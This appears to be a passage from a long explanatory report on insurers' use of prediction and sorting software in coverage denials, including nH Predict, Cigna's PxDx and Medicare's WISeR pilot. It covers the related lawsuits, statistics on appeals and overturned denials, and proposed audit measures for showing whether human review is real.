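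Two groups of naviHealth staff handle these cases. Care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, deal with the patient and the facility. About 1,500 of them work on stays already under way. They are allowed to approve more days but not to refuse them, so they send doubtful cases to one of naviHealth's about 122 medical directors, physicians who decide whether coverage continues. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors issue denials, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

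The prediction can still affect when a patient's case reaches a medical director. UnitedHealth says coordinators use the tool to help set review dates, but make the final choice using their clinical judgement. If the software predicts 14 days for the stroke patient, and the coordinator reviews her case on day 12 and refers it, coverage could end on day 14, which would be impossible if the first review were on day 19. A medical director who never saw the prediction might then decide the case independently, but a week earlier because of it. The tool can therefore shorten stays even if physicians make every denial.

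### Four hours in seventeen days

naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. For a 17-day stay, 1 percent is 0.17 days, or about four hours. Insurers pay for these stays by the day, so a coordinator who applied the target to each patient could not allow even one extra day.

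Managers may have applied the 1 percent allowance to the average of a coordinator's cases, which would leave only a little more room to depart from the algorithm. For fifty patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, the total is 850 days, and 1 percent of that is 8.5 days. One patient who needed an extra week would use up most of the allowance.

Even well-calibrated predictions would not keep a coordinator on target. If patients' real needs differed from their predictions with a standard deviation of five days, and the errors averaged zero over the long run, the average for 50 patients would still miss a 1 percent target by chance about four times in five. To meet it regularly, a coordinator would have to fit patients' stays to the predictions.

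The target is good evidence of what managers wanted, but it doesn't show how often coordinators met it or how many of the cases they referred ended in a denial.

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* allege that the company used nH Predict in place of its physicians. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and told the court that some of the plaintiffs' questions rested on a "faulty premise".

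### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

The Lokken family and others sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare statute displaces them, but he let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. Both depend on the plan's coverage document, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims.

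The case is therefore about who made the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that any patient needed more care. If its physicians made the decisions, UnitedHealth could win even if many denials were mistaken. The plaintiffs use the same reasoning in one of their theories of damages, arguing in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they were buying a review process that nH Predict had replaced.

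UnitedHealth wanted the parties to investigate first whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins then ordered much broader disclosure on 9 March 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs:

- its policies and staff training on skilled nursing claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using the tool;
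- documents on how nH Predict works, who developed it and whether they designed it "to supplant physician decision-making";
- any savings it projected on post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, when it bought naviHealth;
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017;
- the membership of its internal AI Review Board and the board's work on nH Predict;
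- documents from government investigations into its use of AI for post-acute claims.

UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's source code, data, rules and medical guidelines. That matters little to the plaintiffs in this dispute, because the personnel records could show what happened to a coordinator who allowed 21 days when the software predicted 14, though the code might explain why it predicted 14. An outside researcher would need the code and data much more, to find out whether the predictions were any good.

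UnitedHealth asked for more time to hand over the documents, saying it was hard to collect records going back nearly nine years, and the judge moved the deadline from 30 March to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Giving documents to the plaintiffs does not make them public, so the most informative ones may become public only if a lawyer quotes them in an open filing.

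No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the physicians' place, and a trial is at least a year away. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. Both sides must be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. These dates may slip. On 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence, based on the principle that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from that hearing also moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to 14 October and asked the parties to propose changes to the later dates.

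Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action on nearly identical allegations in *Barrows v. Humana*. In July the court gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to serve expert reports on class certification, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealthcare covers 29 percent of Medicare Advantage members and Humana 18 percent, according to Ziegler (2026), so the two cases involve the insurers of nearly half the programme's members.

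### Cigna's batches

Cigna's PxDx system is much simpler than nH Predict. It applies a fixed rule, comparing the diagnosis code on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will cover that test or procedure. If the code is on the list, Cigna can pay automatically. If not, the claim goes into a batch that a company doctor rejects on medical grounds.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (2023), reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The investigation found that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

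A doctor who signs a batch of 50 claims in a minute averages 1.2 seconds per claim even without reading any of them, so that average doesn't show that a doctor glanced at each claim.

Cigna says PxDx is a sorting tool that involves no AI and helps it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive services. It also says that nobody goes without care as a result, because the review takes place after treatment. The timing is a fair point, and it distinguishes PxDx from tools that affect coverage during treatment. But the patient may still have to pay the bill, and may hesitate to have the test again.

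Under this defence, the insurer's doctor also has no obvious purpose. Unless comparing two codes is enough to settle whether a claim is payable, in which case the doctor's signature adds nothing, somebody has to read the file. For example, a family doctor might order a vitamin test because of a patient's bone pain and medical history but enter only the code for a routine check-up. The software would correctly report a mismatch, but a reviewer would have to open the notes to discover that the test was justified.

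Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, claiming that it had denied them the "thorough, individualized physician review" their policies guaranteed (complaint quoted in Ziegler). On 30 October 2026 they asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The batches may help them, because people can sue together more easily when a company treated them all alike than when its doctors considered each claim separately.

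The court's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April, set deadlines of 23 December for Cigna's response to that request and 24 February 2027 for the patients' reply. The patients filed the request two weeks after the order's deadline for it, so the court has probably moved the later dates too.

### The Senate's figures on post-acute care

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna, handled requests for post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of these requests in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Judge Elkins ordered the company to hand over older records, citing the doubling of its denial rate after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

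The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the figures are weak evidence about nH Predict itself. Many insurers relaxed prior authorisation early in the pandemic, so the 2020 rate may have been unusually low. In addition, the Senate's rates cover requests for approval before care began, whereas the Lokken case is mainly about ending stays already under way. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on the tool to deny prior authorisation, and that coordinators stopped using it for those reviews in May 2023.

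Denial rates can also rise when physicians review requests carefully. If software flags twice as many requests as doubtful, and physicians deny the same share of flagged requests, denials will double. The Senate's figures would be more informative if they showed how many requests the software flagged and how many of those physicians approved.

### Medicare's own experiment

A government pilot provides one of the few published figures of this kind. Traditional Medicare had almost never required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. CMS hired six technology companies to review requests in six states for services such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve-stimulation implants and skin substitutes. The companies use AI to make an initial decision, and a licensed clinician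 must approve any denial, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

In Texas, the pilot approved 62 percent of requests initially and 84 percent after human review, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Healthcare Dive. Reviewers therefore approved 58 percent of the requests that had not passed at first (22 of every 38). If the software had recommended refusing all of those requests, the clinicians overruled it more often than not.

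But two other explanations are less flattering. PYMNTS describes the 62 percent as approvals on first submission, so some doctors may have sent in missing records before the second decision. The software may also have passed doubtful requests to clinicians without recommending denial, in which case clinicians who approved them were not disagreeing with it. In the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says it approves most online requests in real time, which suggests the software mainly picks out easy approvals.

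Results in other states were very different. In Washington, one contractor had approved only 47 percent of the requests it decided by 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. The warning is in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. An average across all six states would therefore combine clinicians' decisions with requests that nobody had reviewed.

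The pilot's payment rules give contractors a financial reason not to let their reviewers disagree with the algorithm. Contractors earn up to 25 percent of what Medicare saves, and CMS's own actuary warned that this created "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. A contractor could earn $250 by refusing a $1,000 injection, while approving it would produce no saving to share. CMS reduces payments to contractors with low quality scores by only 5 to 10 percent, so the worst performer would still get about $225 for that refusal. Contractors get nothing for a denial reversed on appeal, which is a stronger deterrent if patients and doctors appeal.

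Some of the denials are probably right. Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. A reviewer who refused many requests for skin substitutes might be doing what CMS hoped for.

In the first study of the pilot's effects, researchers used a large database of health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 percent and the other targeted services by about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The pilot probably caused the fall, because services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change. For injections, the effect shrank from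 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second. The study can't distinguish justified denials from unjustified ones.

Nobody knows how much of the fall came from denials. Some doctors may have stopped requesting the services, in which case no reviewer would have seen those patients' cases. Other requests were still awaiting a decision. In the University of Washington's medical system, decisions took 15 to 20 days in April, compared with one to three days before the pilot, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for injections. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a denial and another four weeks for an approval.

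Within three months, CMS had sent at least four of the six contractors in its prior authorization pilot requests for information or corrective plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The requests described delays, technical failures and poor communication. The delays don't show that anyone was reading cases carefully. EFF argues that a human reviewer protects patients only if the reviewer has enough time to evaluate a request and the authority to override the AI.

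Two contractors referred Think Global Health's question about denials to CMS, according to *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* that EFF had published more than 800 further pages of records on 27 October.

### Data that would show real review

Insurers and Medicare's contractors could calculate most of what an outsider needs from their own computer logs.

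| Measure | What would suggest a token review | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Many denials within seconds, with no clinical notes opened | An average, or a file left open while the reviewer does something else |
| Rate of departure from the tool | Almost no approvals where the software recommended denial | Counting cases in which the software made no recommendation |
| Variation among reviewers | Reviewers with identical, near-total agreement and very short times | Comparing reviewers who handle different kinds of patient |

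The share of denials that took less than, say, 30 seconds is a more useful measure of review time than the average, because a few long cases can hide thousands of short ones. The log should also show which documents the reviewer opened, a test PxDx would have failed. Some quick denials are legitimate, for instance when the patient isn't a member of the plan, so the insurer should count only those made on medical grounds.

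The rate at which reviewers depart from the software should be calculated from the requests it recommends denying, because those are the cases where a patient needs the reviewer to disagree. Suppose software approves 700 of 1,000 requests and recommends denying the other 300, and reviewers approve 15 of those 300. The reviewers departed from 5 percent of the recommended denials. An insurer that divided by all 1,000 requests could instead report that reviewers and software agreed 98.5 percent of the time, which would make the software look good.

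A tool like nH Predict produces a number of days, so the equivalent figure is the gap between the predicted day and the day coverage ended. If patients' needs vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of five days, as in the earlier example, only about 8 percent will be ready to leave on the predicted day. If coverage ended that day for half of the patients, it would be hard to argue that the prediction was only a planning aid.

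UnitedHealth could reply that coverage tends to end on days when someone reviews the case, and that the tool only helps schedule the reviews. Researchers could test this by taking patients in similar condition whom medical directors reviewed on the same day of their stay, say day 15, and comparing those with a 14-day prediction to those with a 21-day prediction. If the directors ignore nH Predict, they should deny coverage to both groups at about the same rate. A large difference would suggest that the prediction influences their decisions, unless it reflected something about the patients that the researchers had failed to match.

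Differences among reviewers are easiest to interpret if the insurer assigns cases at random. Suppose each reviewer handles 200 cases that the algorithm recommended denying, and reviewers approve the care in 20 percent of them on average. If reviewers differed only by chance, about 95 percent of them would have approval rates between 14 and 26 percent. A reviewer who approves 2 percent may be accepting the recommendations without examining the cases, and one who approves 50 percent may be applying a different standard. If all the reviewers fall within the expected range, the criteria may be clear or everyone may be equally careless. Time logs would help distinguish between these explanations.

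These figures would quickly show whether reviewers were signing off on the algorithm's recommendations without really reviewing them. They would not measure whether reviewers are right when they disagree with the algorithm, which would require independent physicians to examine a sample of files. CMS is in the best position to start publishing them, because it pays the WISeR contractors and can set their reporting terms. For each contractor, it could publish the share of AI-recommended denials that clinicians changed to approvals before any appeal, and the median time clinicians spent on each recommended denial.

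## Whether appeals correct wrong outputs

If an insurer's reviewer accepts a wrong prediction, the patient and the treating doctor can still appeal the denial. But the appeal challenges the insurer's decision, and they usually don't see the output behind it. An appeal can win one patient another week of care while the tool keeps producing the same error for other patients.

### From a telephone call to a federal court

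The quickest route is a peer-to-peer call between the treating doctor and the insurer's physician. It can settle a case the same day if the insurer's physician has missed something, such as a fall the night before. But the treating doctor has to find time for the call, and a refusal that the insurer drops during it may never appear in the insurer's appeal figures.

If a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care in advance, the patient or doctor first appeals to the plan itself, within 65 days of the date on the notice, according to CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*. A plan that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) insurance marketplaces have no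 such automatic step.

If the plan is ending care already under way, the patient appeals directly to a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), an outside body that Medicare pays to review these cases.

Patients who lose on either route can appeal to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal court. Court cases are rare because they are slow and expensive, according to ACAAI's *Medicare Advantage appeals process explained*, a guide for allergists. In 2025, the amount in dispute also had to be at least $1,900 for a case to go to federal court.

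### Two days' notice

For a patient in a rehabilitation or nursing facility, the first deadline is by far the tightest. The Medicare Rights Center's *MA Ending Care Appeals Packet* (2026), from a charity that runs a helpline, gives these limits:

| Step | Patient's deadline | When the answer is due |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that cover is ending | None | At least two days before cover ends |
| First appeal to the QIO | Noon on the day before cover ends | By the day cover ends |
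| Second appeal to the QIO, with different staff | 60 days after the first refusal | Within 14 days |
| Administrative law judge | 60 days | No limit |
| Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No limit |
| Federal court | 60 days | No limit |

The allergists' guide gives 65 days for the last two steps, so 60 is the safer assumption.

Suppose the plan will stop paying for the stroke patient's care after day 14. It can hand her the notice on day 12, and she must appeal by noon on day 13. The facility cannot bill her until the QIO makes its first decision, but if she loses, she must pay for any days she stays after coverage ends. CarePartners of Connecticut reminds members in its notice that they can avoid this cost by stopping services by the end date. A patient who misses the noon deadline may still have a right to a fast appeal.

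The patient has to decide whether to appeal without knowing the insurer's reasons. According to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* page, the first notice explains how to appeal, and only patients who appeal receive the detailed explanation of why their cover is ending.

She may never learn that software was involved. The federal rules on written denials, in a May 2025 copy on CustomsMobile, require "the specific reasons for the denial" and a description of the appeal process, but they do not expressly require the plan to disclose its use of an algorithm. The plan could tell her that she no longer needs daily therapy without mentioning the 14-day prediction that prompted the review.

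### The newest figures

The federal figures on reversals come from KFF, a health policy research organisation that compiles the data insurers report, and from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits Medicare. HHS OIG collected its own data on requests for care after a hospital stay.

| Requests | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
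|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, standard requests, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, standard requests, 2025 | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| ACA marketplaces, standard requests, 2025 | 18% | Not reported | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
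| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The first row is from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and counts partial reversals as successes. The three rows for 2025 are from KFF's August analysis of the largest insurers. The last three rows cover 19 Medicare Advantage insurers and are from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which summarises the inspector general's work.

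The apparent fall in the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals, from 80.7 to 67 percent, doesn't show that appeals became harder to win, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. Insurers had to publish only percentages, so KFF weighted the newer figure by enrolment. An insurer that reports no successful appeals might have rejected every appeal or received none.

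How often patients face a denial that is later reversed also depends on how often insurers deny requests, so a high overturn rate alone does not identify the worst decisions. Nursing-facility denials have the highest overturn rate in the table, but insurers deny relatively few of those requests. About two of every 100 nursing-facility requests ended in a denial that the insurer later reversed, compared with about seven for inpatient rehabilitation and about eight for long-term care hospitals. Patients who requested these costlier kinds of care were therefore three or four times as likely to be denied and then win on appeal.

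Reversal rates also differ widely between insurers. In inpatient rehabilitation, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan reversed 86 percent of the denials that patients appealed and Humana reversed 14 percent, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Humana's lower rate could mean that its first decisions were better or that its appeal reviewers were harder to persuade.

An insurer may reverse a denial because the first decision was wrong or because the doctor sent in a missing record. KFF suggests that plans may also want to protect their star ratings, which Medicare publishes to help people choose a plan. A plan's rating goes down if it upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees. A plan that expects few appeals might find it cheapest to deny freely and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals. The figures are consistent with that strategy, but also with careless first reviews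 followed by careful second ones.

Patients who win an appeal still lose time waiting for the decision, and a delay of several days is long for someone who needs to start walking again after a stroke. Nursing-facility patients who appealed waited about six days for a decision, and 17 percent waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center.

### What nobody checked

At KFF's 2024 rates, rounded, patients and doctors appeal 120 of every 1,000 denials (12 percent), and nobody reviews the remaining 880 again. Insurers reverse 96 of the appealed denials (80 percent) and uphold the other 24.

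If every appeal decision was correct, at least 96 denials were wrong. The number of wrong denials would be 96 if all 880 unappealed denials were right, and 976 if they were all wrong. The error rate is therefore between 9.6 and 97.6 percent, and the 80 percent overturn rate can't narrow that range.

A patient who is confused, exhausted or alone may not appeal, however strong the case is. Doctors may also save their effort for the most expensive treatments, as the higher appeal rates for long-term care hospitals suggest. The true figure may therefore not be near the bottom of the range, where it would be if people with good cases appealed and the rest didn't.

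The "90% error rate" attributed to nH Predict is an extreme example. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces it to the Lokken complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If those rates applied to 10,000 denials, there would be 20 appeals, 18 reversals, and 9,980 denials that nobody had checked. The number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998, so the alleged rates don't show how often the tool is wrong.

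Patients don't appeal against stays for being too long, so appeals reveal almost only errors that deny care. The newsletter also describes this pattern as suspicious, but it would appear whether or not nH Predict is biased towards short stays. To test for that bias, researchers would need to compare the tool's predictions with the care that a full range of patients needed.

The 95 and 97 percent figures for nursing facilities are better documented, but they concern requests for admission, whereas the Lokken case is mainly about stays that ended early. The figures come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests in June 2024. The insurers themselves made the reversals. naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests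 internally and 9 percent for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials.

UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for these reviews a year earlier. If so, the 97 percent figure is not evidence about the algorithm. naviHealth also doesn't stand out much on this measure. If patients appealed its denials about as often as anyone else's, the overturn rate for everyone else was still a little over 90 percent. The problems with first decisions on nursing-facility admissions therefore extended well beyond one company's software.

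### Checking a random sample

The inspector general's 2022 audit avoided the selection problem by examining a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed. The sample consisted of 250 requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. For a sample that size, the margin of error is about four percentage points. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that these denials often involved care after a hospital stay.

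The 13 percent error rate is much lower than an overturn rate of 80 or 90 percent might suggest, but appeals still left many wrong denials in place. According to KFF, patients appealed only 7.5 percent of denials in 2019, and a little over 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed about six of every 100 denials, while about 13 of every 100 were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected a wrong denial, more than half of the wrong denials stood. The real proportion was probably higher, since some appeals succeeded only because the doctor supplied new records. This comparison is rough, because the audit covered one week and KFF's figures cover the whole year.

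The 13 percent figure shouldn't be applied to nH Predict or to 2026. It averages across many services and insurers, most of the decisions may have involved no prediction, and CMS tightened its coverage rules for 2024.

A regulator could repeat the exercise for a particular tool at little expense. In the example of 1,000 denials, suppose independent physicians reviewed a random 100 of the 880 that nobody appealed and found 20 wrong. The best estimate would be 176 wrong denials among the 880, or 272 in total with the 96 already reversed. Allowing for chance, the total would probably lie between about 210 and 350, a range of about 140 compared with 880 without the review.

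Public data won't make this possible soon. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the inspector general lists the recommendation as unimplemented. Even those data wouldn't necessarily show which denials began with software. According to KFF's August analysis, a bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would go further and require plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

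### Having to win more than once

QIOs are independent of the plans, so there is less reason to suspect that their decisions about ending care reflect an insurer's wish to protect its rating. Acentra Health, the QIO for 29 states, sided with the patient in 48 percent of the Medicare Advantage nursing-facility cases it described in January 2026, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026).

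According to the newsletter *Case Review Connections*, Acentra Health's reviewers initially disagreed with 42 percent of the notices to Medicare Advantage patients and 37 percent of those to patients in traditional Medicare, where no private plan decides when to stop paying. The two rates are close, so a high rate of disagreement is weak evidence that an algorithm is to blame. However, Medicare Advantage members filed about 12 times as many appeals per person. They filed 93 percent of the appeals while making up 51.6 percent of beneficiaries in Acentra's states.

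Some of that volume comes from patients who had already won. Acentra found that 27 percent of the plans' notices were repeats during the same stay, according to *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026), a paper for the Center for Medicare Advocacy. One patient received 12. Acentra's chief medical officer said the notices often came at regular intervals, such as every week. Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77 percent of the repeat appeals.

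Lipschutz also cites Acentra's figure that 92 percent of patients still needed skilled care when they got the notice. That figure and the 48 percent can't cover the same group of patients, because reviewers who thought 92 percent needed care would have sided with far more than half of them. The 77 percent figure is safer to use for repeat appeals.

A patient who is likely to win each appeal can still be unlikely to finish her stay if she has to appeal repeatedly. If she has a 77 percent chance each time and the decisions are independent, her chance of winning six in a row is only about 21 percent. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis who broke her leg and got her first notice seven days into a stay that her doctors expected to last at least eight weeks. She appealed six times, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals. She left after the last denial,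 her pressure wounds worsened, and surgeons had to amputate her leg. Lipschutz doesn't link her denials to any software, and no one can know whether a longer stay would have saved the leg.

Weekly notices would be expected if the insurer's system kept the old end date, or set a new review date, without taking account of the QIO's decision. Staff working to a schedule could produce the same pattern. Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026) lists plans' reliance on "timelines rather than individualized clinical review" as one cause of repeat appeals, along with facilities' poor records and out-of-date treatment goals.

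Since January 2025, CMS guidance has required a plan that lost an earlier appeal to state what has changed in the patient's condition before it ends coverage again. This is a good rule because a plan can't satisfy it just by saying that the patient has now stayed 21 days. But the statement goes in the detailed explanation, which a patient receives only after appealing again. Lipschutz wants plans to wait at least 14 days after losing an appeal before they can issue another notice, which would help even patients who are too tired to appeal again.

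### What a patient would need to know

Contesting a decision requires specific grounds as well as someone to appeal to. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. To do so, they argue, patients need information about the data the system used, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the clinicians, but they don't need to follow the mathematics.

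Their account concerns diagnosis, but it also fits the stroke patient's dispute. She could ask whether the software's prediction accounted for the two flights of stairs up to her home, whether anyone had tested the software on people like her, and how often its predictions for stroke patients are a week too short. The question about the division of work may be the most useful in insurance disputes. If the physician saw the prediction before opening the patient's notes, or never opened them, the patient has a strong argument that nobody reviewed her case.

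Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. It does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a patient who doubts an AI reading of a scan could not use it. It may not cover a private insurer's decision to end a rehabilitation stay either. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which probably delays any practical use of the right.

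European privacy law already goes further in some cases. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could be.

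That kind of explanation would be very useful to a patient. Suppose the stroke patient learned that the software predicted 14 days because her record listed a daughter at home, and that it would have predicted 19 if the record had listed her as living alone. If the daughter had moved out in the spring, the patient could correct the record with one phone call. An Australian pensioner placed at level 3 could see which answer kept her out of level 4.

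The Court also ruled that a company that wants to keep part of its method confidential as a trade secret must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, however, so an insurer could reply that its physician makes the decision. The Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling would help a patient who could show that the physician drew strongly on the prediction, but she might need the explanation to show this.

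None of these rights clearly requires anyone to fix the tool. If an appeal reveals that a program ignores stairs, the insurer can grant that patient her extra week and change nothing else. A better rule would make the insurer search its other recent denials for the same fault and reopen those affected, including any that nobody appealed. Individual appeals rarely examine the software closely enough to find such faults. The Arkansas lawsuits came closer to a broader correction, because the cerebral palsy error they exposed also affected people who had never sued.

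### Appeals drafted by AI

Patients can now use AI services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable to draft appeal letters from a denial notice and their own details. These services could help most when the effort of appealing is the main obstacle. A patient who has until noon the next day to appeal has little time to write a letter, and a doctor with 30 denials may appeal only two or three.

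There is little evidence that the letters work. Claimable has advertised a success rate of around 80 percent, but Medicare Advantage appeals overall succeeded about as often in 2024. Claimable's customers have different insurers and kinds of denial, so the similar rates don't show whether its letters help. A fair test would randomly offer the service to some patients who had just received a denial and not to others, then compare how many in each group got the care. Including patients who never appealed would capture the benefit of getting more people to try.

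Wider use of these tools could also lower the overturn rate while increasing the number of denials reversed. Suppose they tripled appeals in the earlier example from 120 to 360, and half of the 240 new ones succeeded. Insurers would reverse 216 denials instead of 96, but the overturn rate would fall from 80 to 60 percent. An insurer could present that fall as proof that its first decisions had improved.
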